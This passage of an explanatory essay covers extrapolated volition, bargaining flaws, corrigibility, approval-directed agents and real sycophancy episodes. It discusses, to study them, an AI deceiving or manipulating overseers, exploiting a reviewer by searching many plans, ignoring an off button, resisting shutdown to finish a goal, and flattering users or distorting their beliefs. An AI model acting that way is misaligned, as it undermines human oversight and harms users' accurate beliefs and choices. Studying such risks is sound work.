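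Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. Alice might give up her threat if it stopped working, but it is harder to bargain with someone who wants the suffering for its own sake.

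### What a few fanatics could demand

Arbital's account of CEV draws on the parliament that Bostrom proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each person has a delegate who negotiates over what the AI will do. Under simple majority voting, 51% could ignore everyone else, so the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with a group holding 1% of the votes having a 1% chance of becoming dictator. The lottery never takes place, but bargaining this way gives minorities something to trade. According to Arbital, this should help people who care strongly about animals, because they could use their influence to protect animals and hardly anyone else would gain much by resisting.

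The same rule can give enormous power to people who want others to suffer, as Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose that 1% of humanity are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to go to hell, and that any of the others would create a heaven for all if they became dictator. Count an empty future as 0, heaven as 1 and hell as −100. Before any deal, each ordinary person can then expect

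0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

An empty future would be better than one with hell in it, so the other 99% would let the fanatics have all the resources in the universe in return for a promise not to create hell.

If hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary people's expected value is negative once fanatics make up more than 1/(1 + h) of the population, a share that shrinks as hell gets worse.

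| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Share of fanatics needed | Number of people out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 727 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

The fanatics may also get some of the suffering they want. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −1,000, a 1% share of fanatics would reduce everyone else's expected value to −9.01. The majority would then prefer even a certain punishment worth −9. The fanatics would accept this deal if they preferred a certain but lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one, as Cederborg assumed. A more intelligent AI makes the problem worse because it can imagine more terrible hells, which frighten the delegates into larger concessions.

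In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably should not have tried in the first place. The Arbital entry dates from 2016, so the flaw had gone uncorrected for about seven years. Cederborg assumed that each delegate represented its person perfectly, so the flaw lies entirely in how the wishes are combined, and no improvement in extrapolation would remove it.

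Dropping the lottery would make even a narrow majority all-powerful again. Cederborg instead proposed that the AI count a wish about another person only if the wish expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish would fail both tests, so they could not use it as a threat. He argued that every AI built to do what a group wants needs a protection like this, because otherwise billions of other people decide which wishes about a person the AI will adopt.

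The rule needs a way to decide whom a wish is about. If Fred plans to kill Steve, Steve's wish for someone to stop Fred is about both men. The wish expresses no concern for Fred, but if the AI needed Fred's approval before counting it, the rule would protect the person planning the murder. The AI would have to distinguish harming a person from restraining them, and people disagree about that distinction too.

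The AI could instead do only what leaves everyone at least as well off, by their own standards, as if it had done nothing. The fanatics could not use this rule to create hell. But if just one of them found it intolerable for a powerful AI to leave heretics unpunished, and another found punishing them intolerable, together they could veto anything the AI might do. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules on coherence and influence would probably have stopped the fanatics without letting a single objection stop everything, but they leave most disputes unsettled.

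### If most people stay selfish

A few fanatics can exploit a bargaining rule, but a vote would let a selfish majority decide. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for a hell they would have to live in. But they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not hurt the voters themselves. They might also exclude the other 20% from all further decisions. Yudkowsky admitted that CEV as he then understood it allowed this.

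Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who calls people rotten must be comparing them with something better, and that this better standard comes from a human mind, where an extrapolation could find it. That is a good reason to look for the standard in people, but it doesn't show that most people would choose to live by it. He had the impression that the wish to be a better person is nearly universal, but called this "worthless reasoning" because he had only intuition to support it.

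More recent discussion has not produced much better evidence. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that the extrapolated wishes of almost anyone, including most dictators, would lead to a world full of flourishing people. On this view, dictators commit most of their cruel acts to stay in power and would have little reason to continue once they were secure. Someone who hated Bob might torture him forever, but would be unlikely to make trillions of copies of him to torture, so nearly all of the universe would be left for better things.

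Several readers disagreed. One said that many people enjoy terrorizing others as well as being admired by them. A religious zealot who stopped believing in God might still feel that a just world must have people burning in hell. Another reader replied that cruelty could be a normal part of human values and people could still reliably give it up on reflection. The argument depends largely on whether they do, and nobody in the discussion had data about it.

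In a reply to *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one reader guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when not under pressure. This would be reassuring if the AI needed broad agreement, since 1% of humanity could not provide it. If a randomly chosen person would dictate the outcome whenever the delegates failed to agree, the estimate would be alarming, although someone with more sadism than empathy wouldn't necessarily want everybody to go to hell.

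Arbital proposes a check for the case in which most people turn out to be selfish. The AI first works out the coherent wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of the people who contributed to building it, weighted by their contributions. It uses the second result only to approve or reject the first. If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

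The AI also has to remove some strategic thinking from the extrapolation. People's extrapolated selves might adjust their wishes to pass the check if they knew about it, and the contributors might reject a tolerable result because they hoped to like the fallback better. The AI ignores both considerations, so that the contributors reject a result only if they find it too horrible to allow.

The justification for the fallback is a kind of poetic justice. If using power without regard for others is acceptable, selfish people cannot fairly complain when the contributors exclude their selfish parts. If it is not acceptable, those parts had no claim to be included.

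The contributors choose among only three outcomes, so they have no more influence than Yudkowsky allowed programmers who tried different definitions of volition. But the filter in the fallback can change the result much more than the votes do. If 90% of people were selfish, the filter could remove most of what they wanted, and the outcome would mainly reflect the other 10%. The AI would also have to predict how each person would behave with unlimited power, which almost nobody has ever had. And the check works only if the contributors are less selfish than everyone else, because equally selfish contributors would approve the first result.

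### Whose wishes count

Before the AI can measure agreement, somebody has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky argued for including all of humanity. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to extrapolate the whole world's wishes. They would want to tell him to include only Muslims, but they would know he would never agree, so they would have to give him the same advice. He concluded that he should follow it himself.

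Arbital settles on all the people now alive and considers several ways of widening the group.

| Who else might count | Arbital's answer |
|---|---|
| Other mammals | Leave them out. People who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, and extrapolated animals might want terrible things. |
| Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe | Leave them out. Many may have utterly alien wishes, and humanity can include them later if that is a good idea. |
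| The dead | Leave them out. They cannot object, and the living can decide to include them. |
| Infants and isolated peoples | Include them. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring them would be unfair. |

Much of this relies on letting extrapolated humanity correct the list of who is included. If animals should have a vote, people who knew more would presumably give them one. But the same reasoning would allow the programmers to extrapolate only themselves, since they too would presumably include everyone else if that was right. The Arbital article addresses this with a political reason for including living people, who can support the project, oppose it, or become angry if its builders ignore them, while animals and the dead cannot.

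Infants and isolated peoples cannot do so either, so the argument for including them must rest mainly on fairness. Fairness to anyone who will live in the future might be a reason to include animals after all. Leaving animals out also means relying on people to speak for them. Forethought is skeptical about this, noting that past moral progress often came from groups that campaigned for themselves. The chickens that people kill, about 200 million a day, cannot do that.

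One reader of the Arbital page objected that "everyone alive, with equal weight" is not an obvious point of agreement. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might want equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. If the aim is to prevent a fight, it would seem more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would greatly reduce the power of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. A company of 5,000 people would have less than 0.0001% of the total weight.

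Yudkowsky had a partial answer to people who claim a larger share, which was that the programmers can ignore any advice that contains the adviser's own name. This rules out Dennis's claim that it would be fair for him to own the world, but not a rich person's recommendation to weight everyone by wealth, because that rule contains no names.

Someone could also reply that AI will make everybody so rich that the shares hardly matter. The reader accepted this for people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and they cannot all get their way however rich they become. Trade runs into the same limit when people's wishes keep growing with their resources. The case for equal weights is therefore mainly moral. It may be a good case, but the programmers would have to settle the question before the AI could consult humanity's wishes.

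### Doing without a single answer

An AI could avoid most of these problems by giving each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. Humanity as a whole could later decide to let individuals go their own way. But if the programmers began with separate individuals, nobody could change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

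Infants show how much such rules would matter. A six-month-old does not want to become an adult, because that expectation exists only in the parents' minds and the child's genes. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's present wishes might turn it into a vastly more capable infant. Most parents would be horrified, but a strictly individual system would not count their wishes. Yudkowsky preferred to leave the question to humanity, but accepted that later generations might condemn him for letting a majority decide it.

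A libertarian who questioned Yudkowsky was uncomfortable with a system that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answered that choosing libertarianism for all humanity would also be an imposition. That is fair, but choosing a collective procedure for all humanity is equally an imposition. His better argument is that a collective procedure is easier to undo, though this holds only if the majority would be willing to give up its power.

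Neither *Positive Alignment* nor *Position* looks for a complete shared answer. *Position* describes a floor of honesty and predictable rules, which people could probably agree on much more easily than on an ideal future. But this floor would not stop Cederborg's fanatics, because they are sincere about what they want, the AI would describe their wishes accurately, and the parliament would follow its rules exactly. To stop them, the floor would also have to limit what people may do to one another.

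## The argument that short-horizon tasks avoid these problems

An AI that books a meeting does not have to decide how much fanatics may demand of everyone else. It needs no theory of moral growth and no forecast of what anyone will value in fifty years. Some researchers have concluded that people could get most of what they want from AI, at much less risk, by giving it tasks of this kind. The basic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

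1. A near-term request usually concerns a familiar situation, so there is plenty of evidence about what people want in it.
2. The person who made the request can tell whether the result is what they wanted.
3. If it isn't, they can undo it before it does much harm.
4. Nobody needs a view about the far future to carry it out.
5. Therefore, an AI that carries out only near-term requests needs very little extrapolation, and a rough model of people's values is good enough.

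Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, described two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An *ambitious* value learner works out what a person wants of the very long run. It could carry on if they died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A *narrow* value learner works out what its user is trying to do now, such as arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. The two tasks fare very differently against the difficulties of extrapolation:

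| Difficulty | Arranging a meeting for Tuesday | Governing after humanity has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which improved self to consult | Almost any version of the user would pick the same hour. | Different versions may want different civilizations. |
| Inferring values from behavior | The AI can study thousands of earlier meetings. | Nobody has ever done this. |
| Mistaking a means for an end | Someone wastes an hour. | The AI may pursue the means forever. |
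| Errors that add up | There are few steps, and the user sees the result. | There are countless steps, and nobody is left to object. |
| Values that change | They hardly change by Tuesday. | The AI must guess how people would have changed. |
| Redesigned minds | The user's mind stays as it is. | The AI may have to design the minds of the new inhabitants. |
| Combining many people's wishes | A few people can negotiate. | The wishes of billions conflict, and none of them can negotiate. |

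The comparison favors the meeting partly because the tasks differ in much more than horizon. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve and asks an assistant to find an evening this week when Steve will be alone. This is also a scheduling task, and Fred can easily check the result, but nobody can undo the murder that follows, and Fred's volition is against it. A short horizon therefore makes the premises more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee any of them.

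Even for equally short tasks, the premise about checking also depends on how many plans the AI considers. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful in a way that makes a reviewer rate it above every honest plan. An assistant that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An assistant that considers ten million will almost certainly find one, and if it proposes whatever gets the highest rating, the reviewer will approve a harmful plan.

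Even if all its premises hold, the argument does not show that near-term tasks are enough. People who use AI only for short tasks, such as booking meetings, might still lose control of the future to someone whose AI makes better long-range plans. The main versions of the argument address this problem differently.

### A limited AI first and CEV later

Yudkowsky's version of the argument postpones the long-range questions. On Arbital, he argued that CEV is far too difficult for the first very capable AI. The AI would be carrying out an open-ended mission on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The goal is also recursive, because the AI must work out what people would want, including how they would want it to work that out. Even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to contain value judgments that nobody knows how to program.

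The programmers would probably have to teach the AI what these phrases mean. Yudkowsky pictured three layers: a system that learns goals, an agent, built on that system, that does what its instructors know they mean, and CEV as an instruction to that agent. If each layer independently had a 90% chance of working the first time, there would be about a 73% chance that all three did.

He therefore thought that if very capable AI was twenty years away or less, its builders should plan for a Task AGI, which would carry out some relatively simple act that removed the immediate danger from other AI projects. CEV would be what everyone could agree in advance to try next.

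This plan fits the basic argument only loosely. An act large enough to end a worldwide danger affects everyone, is unlike anything people have done before, and may be impossible to reverse. The task is limited mainly in that people choose it and it ends. A Task AGI would need far less knowledge of human values than CEV, but the people choosing its task would need very good judgment about the consequences.

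### Agents that consider the next act

Christiano's version relies on much smaller steps. He used the term *act-based agents* for AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences about what the AI does next. Arbital lists three kinds. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner the one its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner the one its user would prefer.

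In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano argued that these designs tolerate certain errors well. An AI with only a very vague understanding of people could still guess that its user would not approve of being killed. But an AI pursuing a slightly wrong picture of the ideal civilization might kill its user as a step toward that civilization.

Act-based agents could also avoid the trap that Marklund and colleagues found, in which an agent stays forever at an instrumental goal. An agent that chose its next state only by how much the person valued it would move on, because in their numerical example the terminal goal has a value of 99.0 and the instrumental goal 97.0. This works if the person's judgments of single steps take account of where those steps lead.

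Giving an AI a goal that concerns only the next few moments is a different and more dangerous idea. In the discussion of evhub's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), the reader abramdemski imagined an AI that cares only about the next second. It would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the other half. Similarly, an AI that cares only about making ten paperclips today has no reason to prefer a successor that shuts down tonight to one that makes ten paperclips a day forever. An act-based agent would avoid both outcomes because its user cares about what happens afterward, even if the agent has no long-range goals of its own.

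### A basin of corrigibility

Christiano also thought that an AI with a somewhat mistaken idea of its user's wishes might help correct the mistake. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he called an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they have built the right AI, fix mistakes in it, stay informed and remain in control. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for an AI that doesn't resist being switched off.

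An act-based agent stops when its overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to stop at that moment. This makes it an exception to Omohundro's argument that almost all capable systems will protect their goals. Omohundro treated preferences about an agent's own utility function as unusual, but Christiano expected them to be normal for powerful AI, as they are for people.

The alternative is an AI that shares people's long-term values and accepts correction only because it serves those values. Christiano considered this fragile. If the AI's idea of a good civilization differs slightly from its overseers', every correction moves the world away from what the AI wants, and it becomes their adversary. A corrigible AI could have the same mistaken idea and still want its overseers to find the mistake.

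The difference matters most when AI systems help design their successors. Most agents would want successors that share their own preferences, mistakes included. A corrigible AI prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, and it knows that the overseer wants its understanding of those preferences to improve. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out close to corrigible tends to become more so. On this view, programmers need to get close enough to corrigibility but don't need to achieve it exactly.

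A toy model shows what the claim requires. Let e be the error in one AI's understanding of what its overseers want. Suppose that its successor's error is

e′ = 2e² + d

The first term is the old error that remains after correction. When e is small, the AI cooperates well and most of the error disappears. When e is above 0.5, the AI misunderstands correction itself and passes on more error than it started with. The second term, d, is new error from building a more capable system.

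| New error per generation | What happens to later generations |
|---|---|
| 0 | Errors below 0.50 shrink toward zero. |
| 0.10 | Errors below about 0.36 settle near 0.14. |
| 0.13 | Every error eventually grows out of control, even from a perfect start. |

The basin is gone in the last row, but it would take a long time to notice. The error starts at zero, reaches 0.23 after eight generations and 0.30 after twenty, and passes 0.5 only in the twenty-seventh. Nobody has measured anything like these numbers for real systems. The argument for a basin therefore depends on how much error each step in capability adds, as well as on how willing the AI is to accept correction.

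Christiano acknowledged that some apparently small changes to a mind could take it out of the basin, but he was optimistic because he thought corrigible behavior is easy to learn. He argued that an AI considering an action because it would deceive the overseer should easily predict that the overseer would object. Yudkowsky suggested that this only looks easy to humans. Christiano replied that working out whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should also be clever enough to see that they would mind.

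But an AI can predict an objection without acting on it. According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction to the alignment problem, training on human feedback might teach an AI to pursue what the person would want if they knew all the consequences, or it might teach the AI to give answers the person will like. Whether the person will like an answer is simpler to predict and matches the feedback more closely, since people sometimes reward answers by mistake. More intelligence would help the AI pursue either goal.

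Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might learn a principle of correction while it was less intelligent than people and interpret it very differently once it was more intelligent. He wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano did not expect to find a usable one, and hoped instead that AI systems would learn corrigible habits of reasoning from human supervision. He granted that these habits could fail in unfamiliar situations. As evhub pointed out, nobody can confirm that an AI always behaves acceptably just by watching it, since that would require testing every possible input. Someone would have to look inside the AI for the mechanism that makes it corrigible, but nobody has described that mechanism precisely enough to recognize it.

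### Three bridges to the long run

Christiano doubted that narrow value learning would be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. An AI that only corrects errors its user would readily recognize can't offer them. According to Arbital, he wrote that it isn't clear whether "anything short of the maximally ambitious approach can solve the problem". He still thought researchers had dismissed the narrow approach too quickly, and he described three ways it might lead to good long-run results.

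One approach is for the AI to pursue instrumental goals that are useful whatever people eventually want. A user could ask it to acquire resources, keep them under the user's control, and help the user understand the world. The AI could use its full abilities on these tasks without taking a view on population ethics or the ideal civilization, and it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old may not know how she will want to live at seventy, but savings, good health and a sound education would be useful in almost any life she might choose.

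An AI could also guide deliberation. It may be unable to predict what someone would conclude about the far future, but it can often detect when they are reasoning badly by their own standards. For example, if a committee that wants to weigh evidence correctly counts the same evidence twice because it appears in two reports, the AI can point this out without working out what the committee should decide. Repeated over a long discussion, with plenty of advisers and time, such help might produce conclusions that people could use to define their values.

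Christiano called the third *bootstrapping*. A person working with AI assistants can make and carry out more sophisticated plans than they could alone. The assistants only have to help with the person's next few goals, but one of these goals may be to build better assistants.

These bridges differ in how much extrapolation they avoid. An AI needs almost no extrapolation to point out a double count. Guiding Nadia's deliberation about her kidney would be harder, because her two improved selves disagree about whether a rush of sympathy is an error. An AI that removed the sympathy would already have chosen the calm Nadia. Christiano also allowed the deliberation to be hypothetical, with the AI predicting how it would end. For one person, this comes close to extrapolated volition. If people do the deliberating themselves, the AI can leave the long-range choice to them.

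Bootstrapping could also lead a person away from their original values one acceptable step at a time, as the pills do in the Gandhi thought experiment. Corrigibility is supposed to prevent this by making each system try to notice and repair such drift, so bootstrapping is only as reliable as the tendency of corrigible systems to correct themselves.

### What counts as a short-term preference

In a 2019 comment on evhub's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned the argument that relies on instrumental goals. He asked for a definition of "short-term preferences", a way for an AI to learn them separately from long-term ones, and an explanation of why serving them would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

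His difficulty was with the words "resources" and "control". People may not know what their most valuable resources are. Someone who told an assistant in 1990 to acquire useful resources would probably have thought of land and shares rather than internet domain names. An AI limited to the user's own idea of a resource would miss such things, while a rival with a better idea would not. Control is harder still. If an AI gives someone an argument that changes their mind, they may have learned something or lost control without noticing. To judge which happened, a person needs a view about which influences are legitimate, and that view depends on their deeper values.

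Dai suspected that the phrase had two meanings. When Christiano argued that his agents would be safe, the preferences sounded narrow, like wanting an appointment on Tuesday. They sounded much broader, like wanting flexible influence to use for any purpose, when he argued that the agents could compete with other AI systems.

Christiano answered that he meant short-term preferences *on reflection*, which are what a person would say they want after long and well-informed thought, rather than preferences *as elicited*, which are what they say now when asked. He agreed that a user may be unable to tell whether they are in control, and said this was why the AI had to use the idea of control the user would have on reflection. He also distinguished "short-term" from "narrow". He had meant narrow value learning as one step in training a larger system, and did not expect a narrow learner alone to compete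 with unaligned rivals.

Another participant noticed a problem with the word "short". People like the taste of candy and mostly avoid it because of its later effects, so an AI that considered only the near future might conclude that they really want candy for dinner. Christiano replied that he did not mean this, because he would rank near-future events largely by their later consequences.

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, illustrates this meaning. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move that looks best at once, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search through possible continuations. With unlimited reflection, it would rate each move by

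Q(move) = P(AlphaZero wins, given this move)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can protect its queen or sacrifice it. These are its estimates of the chance of winning:

| Move | At first sight | After a long search |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the queen | 55% | 48% |
| Sacrifice the queen | 20% | 90% |

The ratings in both columns are for the next move only, but they also predict the end of the game, which may be forty moves away. Considering later moves on reflection reversed the choice, so this short-horizon decision depends on reasons that extend to the last move.

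An AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection is in the same position. It decides only what to do next, and it can decide again when it learns more. But to choose well, it must estimate how an improved version of the person would rate the action, and that rating depends on every consequence that the improved person expects and cares about. The rules of chess define winning for AlphaZero, but no such rule defines what a person wants, so reflection has to settle that as well as how to get it.

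Christiano's answer therefore shortens the horizon of each choice but keeps the idealization. The shorter horizon is still useful because the AI can discover a mistake after one action, before it commits to a long plan. But for choices that depend on contested values, the AI needs some of the same extrapolation that makes CEV difficult.

Dai found a further problem with the off button. If a user presses it but the AI believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, an AI that serves reflective preferences should ignore the button. Christiano accepted that people's reflective preferences might favor an AI that wasn't corrigible, and thought its builders might want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard. Dai added that even if an AI easily learned that people want to be able to correct it, it could still be wrong about how they would reflect, or about whose reflection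 it should follow. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said this was the main way the approach might fail.

### Who reviews the plans

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagined an AI called Arthur that takes whatever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. The extra reflection can come from using the ratings Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and the benefit of hindsight. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second and follows what Hugh would say about each after thinking in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. But Hugh with all these resources is also an idealized adviser, and Arthur has to predict his ratings correctly.

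Christiano hoped to build such systems in rounds. People working with AI assistants would make better judgments than they could alone, a new AI would learn to reproduce those judgments efficiently, and people would then use the new AI as an assistant in the next round. This method is known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects IDA because its author doubts that the method would produce very powerful AI, but it tries to keep the idea of approval-directed agents.

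The idea is to have the *current* overseer evaluate the AI's plans before it acts. An AI that optimizes for a high rating at the end can earn one by brainwashing the overseer, but a plan to do so would get a low rating now because the overseer has not yet been brainwashed. This would stop the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Two problems remain. A powerful AI might consider billions of plans, and one person reviewing a plan every minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to review a billion. The AI must therefore use a learned imitation of the overseer, which may differ from the real one. The imitation is also limited by what the overseer understands. In the post's example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to the overseer, so the overseer's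 approval is no guide. If the AI avoids every plan the overseer can't follow, it gives up much of its advantage.

The post uses human pride as a partial model. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, but he imagines Hugh would be appalled by the plan, so he dislikes it before he has done anything. This is some evidence that an intelligent mind can care about approval without wanting to cheat for it. In the comments, Dai asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. The post doesn't claim to have a plan for building an AI that works this way.

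### Making correction the only goal

An AI could be safe because it wants what people would want on reflection, or because it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it regardless of what it wants. Christiano hoped for an agent that accepts correction because its users want to be able to correct it. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a 2024 proposal, arguing that corrigibility will not appear automatically in a system trained to satisfy people's local preferences.

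A user who wants a report by Friday will be pleased to get it on Thursday, but may be less pleased if the assistant stops three times to explain a possible fault in its own design. If training rewards satisfaction with each result, it may teach the assistant to finish reports and say little about its faults. Christiano could reply that on reflection the user would want to hear about the faults, but training would then have to measure reflective preferences, which are much harder to observe.

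Harms also argued against combining corrigibility with another main goal. Summarizing an interview with Harms, Robert Wiblin uses the example of an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. Such an AI has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finds a cure, so its main goal constantly works against its corrigibility. Harms's solution is to train an AI with corrigibility as its *only* goal. It would work on a cure because the people in charge had asked it to, and stop when they told it to.

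Suppose a corrigible AI examines its own code and finds a fault that would make it fill the universe with paperclips. It repairs the fault or shuts itself down. It does the same if it finds code that would make it create a diverse civilization full of flourishing people, because nobody asked for that and its judgment that the result is good might be mistaken. An AI carrying out CEV might keep that code. The corrigible AI doesn't need to decide whether extrapolated humanity would approve.

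This avoids more extrapolation than Christiano's proposal, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who does the correcting. Harms warned that people could easily misuse a corrigible AI and that it should answer only to wise representatives. He thought an almost corrigible AI might help its makers improve it, as Christiano expected, but he also saw pressures in the opposite direction and could not say which would be stronger. His attempt to define corrigibility mathematically failed.

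Agreements raise a related difficulty. If two countries want an AI to enforce a treaty, neither will trust an AI that the other can correct. Christiano suggested that the AI could accept correction from a court, but someone would then have to design a court that both countries trusted.

### Faithfulness to human intent

AI companies already have to decide how far their systems should look past what users say. OpenAI's answer is in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI organized the document around five values and explained that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the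 foundation of this approach" and described it as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.

This is far more limited than ambitious value learning. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had written that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models are supposed to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of authority.

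The new Spec also addresses the difference between elicited and reflective preferences. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns against following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, because this fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's.

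OpenAI's example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it later. An AI that served elicited preferences would send the email, while one that acted on its forecast of the user's reflection might refuse or quietly hold it back. Under the Spec, the model can mention the possible regret and help the user think again, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. The user does the reflecting, so the AI needs to know only enough to raise the right considerations, though its choice of which ones to raise still affects the result.

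The Spec now includes a section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report disagreements with the people in charge. Training may not produce a model that follows these instructions reliably. Mowshowitz welcomed the section but criticized many of the new examples because several principles already point to the same answer in them and they give little help with difficult cases. He also regretted that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. That rule matters to the premise that people can undo mistakes, because a user may not know about a side effect until it is too late to reverse it.

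Asking the user is practical when the task is to write one email. An AI that runs a company for a year may face a thousand choices a day that its instructions don't cover, and it can't discuss them all with the owner. Even if each choice concerns only the next few minutes, the AI has to make nearly all of them by predicting what the owner would say after thinking about it.

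## What happens when AI systems serve short-term preferences

An AI company can ask millions of users what they think of an answer right after they read it, but it cannot ask them what they would say after long thought. ChatGPT users, for example, can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are preferences as elicited, and companies use them to train models and to choose which version to release. Whether that is safe depends on how often people approve of something they would later reject.

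### An update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fueled users' anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

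OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. During training, the model writes answers and the company makes highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. According to OpenAI's longer account, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users' immediate approval was therefore probably one of several causes.

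Users' immediate approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded, which was whether people liked an answer at the time.

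The episode partly supports the argument for short tasks, since OpenAI noticed the mistake and reversed it within a week. But this flattery was blatant, and a milder version could have passed the same trial and stayed in a product that 500 million people used every week.

### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less obvious harm in ordinary conversations with Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or write a public comment that misstates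 their position.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's deeper values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as expressions of regret.

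| What may be distorted | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot. | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The person relies on the AI for all moral guidance. | None found |
| Actions | The person lets the AI make decisions in many parts of life. | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The risk was therefore highest in conversations where the answer depends most on the person's values.

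The researchers then studied more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion.

Users rated conversations with Claude well below average when the conversation showed that they had judged or acted against their own values. Many of these users had already expressed regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average. Approval seems to reflect only the harm that people notice.

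These ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Some may want to defer to an AI, as patients often defer to doctors, so a high rating is not always a mistake.

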